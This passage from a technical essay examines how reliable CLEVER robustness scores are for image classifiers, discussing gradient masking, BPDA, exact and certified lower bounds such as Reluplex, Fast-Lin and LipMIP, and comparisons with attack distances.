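His last point was that CLEVER doesn't check for gradient masking, so it can fail without warning. A user who knows about a staircase can remove it before computing the score, but someone who sees only a high score can't tell whether the network is robust or its gradients have vanished. Anyone who looked at the samples would notice half a million zeros, but masking that only reduces the gradients would be much harder to spot.

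### The reply

Weng and colleagues rejected the criticism in the README of their code repository, huanzhang12's *CLEVER*, calling Goodfellow's comments "inappropriate and not applicable" to their paper. In particular, they said he was wrong to treat every function on a digital computer as a staircase with zero gradient.

They are right that ordinary rounding doesn't make CLEVER's gradients vanish. CLEVER computes gradients by automatic differentiation, which applies the rules of calculus to each operation in the network. Rounding could spoil a slope estimated by changing the input slightly and comparing the outputs. For the function x² at x = 1, comparing the outputs at 1 and 1 + 10⁻⁹ in 32-bit arithmetic would give a slope of zero, because both inputs round to 1. Automatic differentiation gives the correct slope of 2.

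Weng and colleagues also pointed out that CLEVER uses the class scores before the softmax, so a saturated softmax can't hide the gradients. This addresses defensive distillation and similar defences, but not saturated sigmoid units inside the network, which were part of Goodfellow's example.

Reading the scores directly can matter even for networks without defences. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained networks to tell blank from marked bubbles on ballot papers. On three ordinary convolutional networks, standard attacks failed on some images even when they could make changes of any size, because numerical instability made backpropagation return gradients of zero. Mahmood and colleagues fixed this by using a loss based on differences between the scores before the softmax. They didn't compute CLEVER scores, but CLEVER would probably have avoided the problem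 because it uses these differences too. Their results support Goodfellow's warning that numerical masking can arise by accident, and the claim that CLEVER avoids one common form of it.

Another defence of CLEVER was that it samples many random points around the image. Some networks have misleading gradients only very close to the image, and attackers can escape that region by taking a small random step before following the gradient. CLEVER's samples are likely to be outside the region too.

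Finally, Weng and colleagues said that CLEVER is a tool for network designers, who know how their network processes an input. A designer who has added a rounding step can account for it when computing the score. Weng and colleagues did this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) had developed in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* to attack defences with unusable gradients.

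### How BPDA gets a gradient through a staircase

BPDA leaves the forward pass, which computes the scores, unchanged. In the backward pass, which computes the gradients, it replaces a step that has no useful gradient with a similar function that has one. The staircase h changes each value by at most 1/255, so h(x) is close to x, and BPDA can treat the slope of h as 1 instead of 0. It therefore approximates the gradient of g(h(x)) by the gradient of g at the rounded point h(x).

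CLEVER with BPDA draws a random point, rounds it, computes the network's gradient at the rounded point and uses the gradient's norm as its sample. The rest of the procedure stays the same. According to huanzhang12's README, the code for this dates from August 2018, and users should expect roughly the same score with and without an input transformation.

Athalye and colleagues found that an attack can still work when the approximation gives slightly wrong gradients, though it often needs more steps. They also found that the forward pass has to use the real function. When they used the approximation in both passes, the attack became much weaker against one defence and failed completely against another.

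### The DenseNet test

Weng and colleagues tested the method on a 121-layer DenseNet trained on ImageNet, using two transformations that prevent ordinary gradient computation. The first reduced each colour value from 8 bits to 3, which leaves eight levels and is a coarse version of Goodfellow's staircase. The second compressed the image as a JPEG at 75% quality. They selected 100 images, skipped those the network misclassified, and ran CLEVER with 200 batches of 1,024 samples. The average l2 results for the three usual target classes were as follows.

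| | Runner-up | Random | Least likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVER, no transformation | 0.142 | 0.356 | 0.447 |
| CLEVER, bit-depth reduction | 0.102 | 0.262 | 0.347 |
| CLEVER, JPEG compression | 0.115 | 0.278 | 0.363 |
| Carlini-Wagner distance | 0.206 | 0.528 | 0.661 |

Bit-depth reduction lowered the scores by 22% to 28%, and JPEG compression lowered them by 19% to 22%. If the gradients had stayed at zero, CLEVER would have returned 5 for every image, so BPDA prevented the failure that Goodfellow described. Weng and colleagues concluded that the transformations don't increase the network's intrinsic robustness, but they didn't explain why the scores fell. Coarser images might have smaller margins, steeper gradients or both.

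All the average scores are below the attack distances in the table. But Weng and colleagues list only one attack distance for each target class and don't say whether they also attacked each transformed network. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the scores for the transformed networks are below those networks' minimal distances.

There is also a reason to doubt that they are, which the reply doesn't discuss. BPDA gives the gradients of the network behind the rounding step, so the resulting bound limits how far the *rounded* image can safely move. A small change to the original image can become much larger after rounding. With 3-bit colour, 31 (out of 255) becomes 0 while 32 stays at 32, so a one-level change in the input becomes a 32-level change.

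Suppose we raise 676 colour values that lie just below such an edge by one level each. On a scale from 0 to 1, this change has an l2 length of √676/255, or 0.102, the same as the average score for the runner-up class. After rounding, the change that reaches the network has length 3.26. ImageNet inputs have 150,528 colour values, and if these are spread evenly over the levels, about 4,100 of them lie just below an edge. The change might not fool the network, but the proof behind CLEVER doesn't rule out that it could.

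A BPDA attack doesn't have this problem, because the attacker can run the real network on the altered image to see whether the attack worked. CLEVER divides by the approximate gradient norm, and no later step checks the result.

### What the reply leaves open

Weng and colleagues' reply to Goodfellow's staircase example works only if the evaluator already knows about the masking. They say that CLEVER gives a reasonable score "unless backpropagation fails", but their method cannot detect that failure, as Goodfellow had complained.

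Even designers who know every step of their own network may overstate its robustness. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference in 2018, whose designers all claimed they could withstand attackers with full access to the network. Seven of the defences relied on designs that made gradients unusable, and new attacks broke six of these completely and one partially.

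BPDA also works only when a known step has a missing or incorrect gradient and there is a suitable replacement for that step. Attacking a defence that randomly transforms its input requires averaging the gradient over many transformations. If a defence runs many rounds of computation before classifying, its gradients may vanish or explode. Athalye and colleagues dealt with this by rewriting the problem in terms of other variables. If a network learned misleading gradients during training, there is no separate step to replace.

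The evaluator therefore has to identify the masking and choose the right remedy before trusting CLEVER's score. This is much the same work as designing an attack for a particular defence. Weng and colleagues proposed CLEVER so that a robustness score wouldn't depend on the choice of attack. With BPDA, the score still needs no attack, but it depends on the evaluator's skill and honesty. A designer who leaves out the approximation, by mistake or on purpose, gets a higher score.

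### Signs of masking

The most common way to look for masking is to run several attacks and check for results that shouldn't occur if the gradients are useful. Athalye and colleagues listed five:

- An attack that takes one step does better than one that takes many.
- An attack without access to the gradients does better than one with full access.
- An attack that can make changes of any size still fails on some inputs.
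- Random sampling, with 100,000 points or more, finds adversarial examples where gradient-based attacks find none.
- Allowing much larger changes doesn't increase the success rate.

They warned that these signs may not cover every case of masking. *Fluently Lying* (2026), a study of an object detector, still uses one of the signs to argue against masking, because attacks transferred from other models were less effective than attacks with full access. But the study tried no other attacks without gradient access, so this is weak evidence against masking. All five checks also require running attacks, which removes much of the convenience of using an attack-free score like CLEVER.

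*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) reports that two existing tests would have exposed gradient masking in a published defence. One test plots the loss around an input. The plot was full of spikes, with many local minima where an attack could get stuck. Turning off the defence's random preprocessing made the loss surface much smoother, but a significant local minimum remained.

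### Attempts to measure masking

The checks above mostly give a yes-or-no answer. Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, looked for ways to measure how strongly a network masks its gradients. Gomes tried five measures on 25 CIFAR-10 networks, undefended and defended, and preferred two. One is the cosine of the angle between the perturbations from single-step FGSM and ten-step PGD. It is high when the first gradient is a good guide to the direction PGD takes. The other is the average cosine between consecutive PGD steps, which shows how much the attack changes direction.

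The table gives results for six of the networks, with l-infinity changes of up to 8/255. Gomes identified the last four as masking their gradients.

| Network | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Gradient norm | FGSM-PGD cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended ResNet-18 | 43% | 0% | 0.068 | 0.06 |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 35% | 27.5% | 0.020 | 0.72 |
| Adversarial training with FGSM, after a collapse in training | 73% | 0% | 0.397 | 0.07 |
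| Gradient clipping | 54% | 0% | 0.101 | 0.12 |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 76% | 39% | 0.022 | 0.45 |
| Feature Scatter | 71.5% | 39% | 0.021 | 0.48 |

The network that collapsed during FGSM training is a clear case of learned masking. It appears to resist single-step attacks better than the PGD-trained network, but it has no robustness against AutoAttack. It contains no rounding step that BPDA could replace. Gomes's plots show that the loss in such networks rises sharply close to the image and then falls, so the direction of the first gradient soon stops being useful.

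This kind of masking may affect CLEVER less than it affects attacks, because attacks depend on the gradient's direction and CLEVER uses only its size. The collapsed network's gradient norm is nearly six times that of the undefended network, which would tend to lower its CLEVER score. None of the four masked networks has a smaller gradient norm than the PGD-trained one. This is only indirect evidence, because Gomes measured gradients of the training loss at the images, while CLEVER measures gradients of the margin at random points around them.

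*Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) found a similar pattern in networks trained with TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training. Some unstable training runs produced networks with overestimated robust accuracy, and these networks tended to have jagged loss surfaces. Accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack fluctuated only slightly, while two measures of how well an attack converges changed sharply within the same epoch (one pass through the training data). A jagged surface has steep slopes, which should also lower a CLEVER score if CLEVER's samples reach them. CLEVER is most likely to overstate robustness when masking makes a network look flat, as rounding and saturated units do.

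Gomes's preferred measures don't separate the two kinds of masking, or reliably separate masked networks from ordinary ones. The undefended ResNet-18 has a cosine of 0.06, about the same as the collapsed network's. Gomes recommends first measuring a network of the same architecture that is known to be robust, which is only possible if such a network is available. On Goodfellow's staircase, the cosine can't be computed because neither attack has a gradient to follow from the image.

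Another check compares the computed gradients with the network's actual behaviour. *DRIFT* (2025) applied it to a defence for ImageNet networks that uses random transformations. For each input, the test took steps of 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001 forwards and backwards along ten random directions, and compared the change in the loss with the slope the gradient predicted. The typical mismatch was between 0.001 and 0.01, and the median gradient norm was 1.67, neither close to zero nor extremely large.

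Goodfellow said CLEVER lacked this kind of warning. On his staircase, the network's output would change as pixels crossed the edges of steps, while the computed slope stayed at zero, so the comparison would expose the problem. A user could run it at CLEVER's random points before fitting the distribution, which would take two extra forward passes for each direction and step size. *DRIFT* takes the small mismatch as evidence that the gradients aren't masked, but the test only shows that they are accurate over distances of up to 0.01. The gradients of a switched-off ReLU unit would also pass the test, even if the unit switched on a little farther away and the margin then dropped steeply.

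## What do methods that prove a lower bound reveal about these scores?

On small networks, methods that prove a lower bound show that a good attack often comes close to the minimal distance, while CLEVER's estimate of the steepest gradient can be more than a third too low. Measuring these gaps requires a reference that doesn't depend on attacks or sampling. This rules out AttackBench's frontier, which only compares attacks with each other. An exact search provides such a reference but is very slow. A certified lower bound takes much less computation, but it may be far below the true distance.

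### Exact search

An exact method writes the network as a set of equations and uses them to check whether any input within distance ε of the original gets a different class. This is difficult because each ReLU unit can be on or off, and a solver may have to consider both cases for every unit. With 60 units there are up to 2⁶⁰ combinations, although most are impossible near a given input.

Mixed-integer programming represents the two cases with a variable a that must be 0 or 1. Suppose a unit's input z can range from −1 to 3. Its output y then has to satisfy

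y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ 3a and y ≤ z + 1 − a.

These conditions force y to equal z if a = 1 and to equal 0 if a = 0. Everything else in the network is linear, so standard solvers can handle the whole problem. Reluplex, the program that produced the exact distances mentioned at the start, also splits units into their two cases, but only where necessary.

Repeating the check at different radii narrows down the minimal distance. Suppose an attack has succeeded at 0.08. If the solver proves that no adversarial example exists within 0.04, the minimum lies between 0.04 and 0.08. If it then finds one at 0.055 while checking a radius of 0.06, the range shrinks to 0.04 to 0.055. The search stops once the range is narrow enough. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes this as the first serious calculation of exact robustness but says it is too slow for large networks.

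### How close the Carlini-Wagner attack came

In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz, Barrett and Dill applied this search to an MNIST network with three layers of 24 units and 97% accuracy, and to an adversarially trained version of it. They tried to get each of ten images classified as each of the nine other digits, which gives 90 cases per network and norm. Each search started from the Carlini-Wagner attack's result and stopped when the range was narrower than 0.001.

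| Network and norm | Searches that finished | Carlini-Wagner distance | Exact distance | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, l-infinity | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 12% |
| Adversarially trained, l-infinity | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 12% |
| Ordinary, l1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 35% |
| Adversarially trained, l1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6% |

The last column averages the differences for individual cases, so it can't be calculated from the two average distances. The third row has too few finished searches to mean much.

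On average, the attack was close to the minimum in l-infinity, but in many cases the exact distance was 30% or 40% lower than the attack's, so the attack's distance was about 43% or 67% above the minimum. This comparison covers only the searches that finished, and the attack may have done worse on the others. On the ordinary network, the attack's average l-infinity distance was 0.042 in the cases that finished and 0.063 over all 90, so the finished cases had closer adversarial examples than the rest.

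Carlini, Katz and colleagues traced the large errors to gradient descent moving away from the nearest adversarial example and settling in a worse local minimum. When they first moved the image slightly towards the nearest example, gradient descent found it. Small random steps didn't help much. Croce and Hein, however, found that more random starts made a large difference for FAB on one network, so restarts don't reliably fix the problem.

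Because the distances are exact, they also measure the defence's effect on these cases in a way that no future attack can change. In the 35 l-infinity cases that finished on both networks, adversarial training raised the average minimal distance from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. But in seven of them the adversarially trained network was less robust, by 13% on average.

### Linear bounds for one ReLU

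A faster method gives up the exact answer and encloses each ReLU between two straight lines. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, used this idea in a method called Fast-Lin. If a unit's input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then

u/(u − l) · z ≤ max(0, z) ≤ u/(u − l) · (z − l).

For the unit above, l = −1 and u = 3, so both lines have a slope of 3/4.

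| Input z | Lower line, 0.75z | ReLU output | Upper line, 0.75(z + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 2.25 | 3 | 3 |

The lines are always 0.75 apart, and the true output always lies in the band between them. A wider range of inputs gives a wider band. If z could range from −10 to 30, the lines would be 7.5 apart. A unit whose input stays positive or stays negative needs no band, because it is linear throughout the range.

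The upper line also follows from the mixed-integer problem. If we let a take any value between 0 and 1, the conditions y ≤ 3a and y ≤ z + 1 − a imply y ≤ 0.75(z + 1). Allowing fractions makes the problem much easier because we no longer have to split it into cases. But it also includes outputs that the real unit can't produce, so the resulting distance is a lower bound on the exact one.

### From one unit to a whole network

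The margin used earlier to show how attacks fail has a single ReLU:

g(x) = 1 − 0.5x₁ − 10·max(0, x₂ − 0.5).

Starting from (0, 0), suppose we want to prove that no l2 change of up to 0.55 makes the margin negative. The unit's input, x₂ − 0.5, then ranges from −1.05 to 0.05, so the lines have a slope of 0.05/1.1, or about 0.045. The unit lowers the margin, so the worst case uses the upper line. Replacing the ReLU with that line gives

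g(x) ≥ 0.75 − 0.5x₁ − 0.455x₂.

The right-hand side is linear, so the formula from the first section applies. Its weights have length 0.676, so a change of size 0.55 can lower it by at most 0.55 × 0.676 = 0.372. The margin therefore stays above 0.378, which proves that no change of size 0.55 or less can alter the decision.

| Radius | Range of the unit's input | Slope of the lines | Proven minimum of the margin | True minimum of the margin |
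|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −1.00 to 0 | 0 | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| 0.55 | −1.05 to 0.05 | 0.045 | 0.378 | 0.493 |
| 0.59 | −1.09 to 0.09 | 0.076 | 0.012 | 0.093 |
| 0.60 | −1.10 to 0.10 | 0.083 | −0.083 | −0.007 |

A binary search over the radius gives a certified lower bound of 0.591, just below the true minimal distance of 0.599. The Lipschitz bound behind CLEVER reaches only 0.5, even with the exact constant, because any larger ball includes the steep region. The linear bound is higher because it accounts for the margin falling steeply only near the edge of the ball.

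In a deeper network, Fast-Lin works through the layers in order.

1. The first layer's inputs to its units are linear in the image, so the dual norm gives their exact ranges over the ball.
2. Those ranges determine the lines for the first layer's units.
3. With the lines in place, the second layer's inputs lie between two linear functions of the image, which give their ranges in turn.
4. The same steps continue to the last layer, where they give a lower bound on the margin.

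At each unit, the sign of the weight that follows determines whether the upper or the lower line gives the worst case. The computation is similar to ordinary matrix multiplication through the network, so it needs no solver. But slack accumulates across layers, because slack in one layer makes the next layer's ranges too wide, which widens the bands between its upper and lower lines.

A second method in the same work, Fast-Lip, bounds the local Lipschitz constant instead. For each coordinate of the gradient, it finds the combination of on and off units that would make that coordinate largest, and takes the norm of all these worst cases. One coordinate may be largest with a unit on and another with the same unit off, so the result can be much too large. It is never too small, so dividing the margin by it gives a certified lower bound.

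### CLEVER next to exact distances

Weng and colleagues compared these bounds with CLEVER scores, exact distances from Reluplex and distances found by the Carlini-Wagner attack on MNIST networks with 20 units per layer. The table gives average l-infinity distances over 100 images. The proven bounds come from a linear-programming method, which solves the relaxed problem exactly and gave slightly tighter bounds than Fast-Lin.

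| Network and target class | Proven lower bound | CLEVER | Exact distance | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers, runner-up | 0.020 | 0.024 | 0.041 | 0.044 |
| Two layers, random | 0.032 | 0.043 | 0.078 | 0.081 |
| Two layers, least likely | 0.046 | 0.066 | 0.117 | 0.122 |
| Three layers, runner-up | 0.017 | 0.022 | 0.042 | 0.048 |
| Three layers, random | 0.025 | 0.039 | 0.068 | 0.081 |
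| Three layers, least likely | 0.033 | 0.057 | 0.104 | 0.112 |

The attack's average distances are 4% to 19% above the exact ones, in line with the 12% in the earlier experiment. CLEVER's averages are 53% to 57% of the exact distances, so they don't overstate robustness, but Weng and colleagues are generous in describing them as close to the true minimum.

Reluplex gave no distances in l2, but CLEVER's scores there can still be checked against the proven lower bounds. In four of six comparisons, the linear-programming bound was higher than CLEVER's average. For the runner-up class on the two-layer network, the bound was 0.564 and CLEVER's average was 0.462. The true average distance must be at least 0.564, so CLEVER's average was at least 18% too low.

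These results are the most favourable for CLEVER because they compare it with the true distance instead of the distance found by an attack. But they are averages, so some individual scores may still have been too high. The ratio of CLEVER to the exact distance is also nearly constant, which is desirable in a score that ranks networks, but the test covers only two very small, similar networks.

### CLEVER's estimate against the exact constant

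A CLEVER score can be below the minimal distance even when the estimated local Lipschitz constant is too low. Jordan and Dimakis (2020) checked the constant directly in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*.

Their method, LipMIP, extends the mixed-integer approach from the network's output to its gradient. The variables that record whether each unit is on or off also determine the gradient, since a unit that is off passes no gradient back. The solver then searches for the point and the combination of unit states with the largest gradient norm. In the ReLU example, it would consider both states of the unit and find the steep region, even if few random points land there. LipMIP handles the l1 and l-infinity norms, and stopping it early still gives a valid upper bound on the Lipschitz constant.

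Jordan and Dimakis also addressed the corners of ReLU networks, where standard software can return a wrong gradient. For example, the function 2x − max(0, x) + max(0, −x) equals x, so its slope is 1 everywhere, but PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, gives 2 at x = 0. They proved that almost every choice of a network's weights rules out such errors, so this isn't a practical objection to CLEVER.

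They compared several methods on two kinds of small network. The first had three hidden layers of 20 units and distinguished handwritten 1s from 7s. They measured its gradients within an l-infinity distance of 0.1. The second had ten inputs and three hidden layers of 20, 30 and 20 units. They trained it on artificial data and measured its gradients over its whole input range. CLEVER used its usual 500 batches of 1,024 samples.

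| Method | What it gives | Average error, MNIST | Average error, artificial data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest of 1,000 random gradients | Never too high | −42% | −33% |
| CLEVER | Estimate | −37% | +28% |
| LipMIP | Exact constant | 0% | 0% |
| LipMIP with fractions allowed | Never too low | +39% | +362% |
| Fast-Lip | Never too low | +63% | +388% |
| Product of the layers' norms | Never too low | +213% | +997% |

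On MNIST, CLEVER's estimate of the local Lipschitz constant was 37% too low on average. CLEVER divides the margin by this estimate, so an estimate that is 37% too low makes the supposed lower bound 59% too high.

Jordan and Dimakis report average errors, not how often CLEVER fell below the true constant, but we can work out a minimum from the average. An estimate can't be more than 100% too low, so for the average to be −37%, at least 37% of the estimates must have been too low. The real share is probably much higher.

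The extreme-value fit contributed little on MNIST. The largest of 1,000 random gradients was 42% too low, and using 512 times as many samples and extrapolating beyond them reduced the error by only five percentage points. On the artificial data, the estimate was 28% too high. No sampled gradient norm can exceed the true constant, so the excess must come from the fitted upper endpoint. This error is on the safe side because it lowers the score, by about 22%, but nobody could have predicted from the samples that the estimates for the two networks would err in opposite directions.

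In CLEVER's own experiments, the sampling ball was much larger than the distance to the nearest adversarial example, which may have made the scores too high. The MNIST result suggests that ball size is not the only cause, because CLEVER still missed the steepest gradients with a radius of only 0.1, roughly the size of the exact l-infinity distances on the similar networks above. Random changes to 784 pixels largely cancel out in each unit's input, so they probably switch far fewer units than a change designed to switch them.

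Sampling also had only a small relative advantage in speed. CLEVER took 21 seconds on the MNIST network and LipMIP took 69, while Fast-Lip took 0.002 seconds and its errors were in the safe direction. Jordan and Dimakis also found that the estimates from all these methods got worse during training, so a test on untrained networks would overstate their accuracy.

Ebihara, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs*, compute an upper bound on the local Lipschitz constant by semidefinite programming, a form of optimisation over matrices, and then run a test that can confirm that the bound is exact. When the test succeeds, the user has the true constant without searching through every combination of units.

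### How large a network these methods can handle

Exact methods quickly become impractical as networks grow. On the MNIST networks with 20 units per layer, Reluplex took 38 seconds to 6 minutes per image with two layers, and 5 to 13 hours with three. Ebihara and colleagues say their optimisation problems are intractable for networks with hundreds of ReLUs, so they construct a smaller network that behaves identically near the input.

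Certified bounds scale further. The linear-programming method worked on networks with up to about 4,000 units, taking 20 seconds to 12 minutes per image. Fast-Lin handled networks with more than 10,000 units in about a minute or less on a single processor core, for the l1, l2 and l-infinity norms. These were fully connected networks for MNIST and CIFAR images, much smaller than the ImageNet networks that CLEVER can score. The figures date from 2018, and newer programs may handle larger networks. But Weng and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee an l1 lower bound within a fixed factor of the minimum for every ReLU network.

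Designing the network for certification avoids much of this computation. Luo and colleagues describe layers with orthogonal weight matrices, which never stretch an l2 change. If no layer can stretch a change, a change of length d moves the list of scores by at most d, and the margin between two scores by at most √2·d. So if the margin is 0.5, the minimal adversarial distance is at least 0.5/√2, or about 0.35, and no search is needed. This method can't certify an existing network that wasn't built this way.

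Randomised smoothing works with large networks because it treats the network as a black box. It adds normal noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the input and returns the most common class. If that class provably wins at least a share p of the noisy copies, the smoothed classifier's answer can't change within an l2 distance of σ·Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and p = 90%, that distance is 0.32. The guarantee doesn't cover the original network, and it holds only with a stated confidence, such as 99.9%, because p comes from a finite sample. A sample can reliably bound a share of votes without further assumptions, but it can't do the same for the steepest gradient, which CLEVER estimates by sampling.

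### Enclosing the minimal distance

The minimal distance lies between a certified lower bound and the distance found by a successful attack. In the one-unit example, the linear bound is 0.591 and DeepFool returns 2.04. An attack that starts from a random point and finds the nearer boundary at 0.60 narrows the range to less than 0.01.

A narrow range means that the lower bound and the attack's distance are both close to the exact minimal distance, but a wide range doesn't show which one is far from it. In the one-unit example it was the attack's distance, but on the small MNIST networks it was mostly the lower bound. For random targets on the three-layer network, the exact distance was 0.068, much closer to the attack's 0.081 than to the lower bound of 0.025.

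The range becomes very wide on larger networks. The table gives Weng and colleagues' average l-infinity distances for random targets, with the best proven bound for each network.

| Network | Proven lower bound | CLEVER | Carlini-Wagner | Attack distance divided by proven bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers of 1,024 | 0.0339 | 0.0708 | 0.1291 | 3.8 |
| MNIST, 3 layers of 1,024 | 0.0243 | 0.0717 | 0.1484 | 6.1 |
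| MNIST, 4 layers of 1,024 | 0.0082 | 0.0793 | 0.1303 | 16 |
| CIFAR, 5 layers of 2,048 | 0.0017 | 0.0147 | 0.0235 | 14 |
| CIFAR, 6 layers of 2,048 | 0.0009 | 0.0131 | 0.0187 | 21 |

On MNIST, the distance found by the attack hardly changes between two-layer and four-layer networks, but the proven lower bound falls by three quarters. The drop is probably due to slack in the linear bounds building up with each layer, rather than the deeper networks being four times easier to fool.

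A higher lower bound doesn't by itself show that a network is more robust, since the network may just be easier to certify. Weng and colleagues took higher Fast-Lin bounds as evidence that two defences work on MNIST. With adversarial training, the three-layer network had an average proven bound of 0.173 for random targets, above the average distance of 0.148 at which the attack had succeeded on the undefended network. These averages come from separate experiments, but if the images were the same, the adversarially trained network must be more robust on average, whatever attacks appear later. Defensive distillation raised the bound from 0.022 to only 0.038, far below 0.148, so its effect on the true distance remains unproven. The benefit of adversarial training is also unproven for the four-layer network, where the bound of 0.112 is below the attack distance of 0.130.

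Replacing a weak proven bound with the CLEVER score narrows the range, but the narrower range might not contain the minimum. On the six-layer CIFAR network, the range would shrink from a factor of 21 to a factor of 1.4. On a quarter of the Inception-v3 images for one type of target, CLEVER exceeded the distance at which an attack had succeeded, so the lower end of the range would be above the upper end.

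Suppose an engineer needs an image to be safe against l-infinity changes of up to 0.01, and the image's bounds equal the averages for the six-layer CIFAR network. The required 0.01 lies between the proven lower bound of 0.0009 and the attack's 0.0187, so those two figures don't settle whether the image is safe. CLEVER's score of 0.0131 would imply that it is. But if CLEVER had underestimated the Lipschitz constant by 37%, as it did on average for the MNIST network, the true constant would guarantee a distance of only 0.0083, which is less than the required 0.01.
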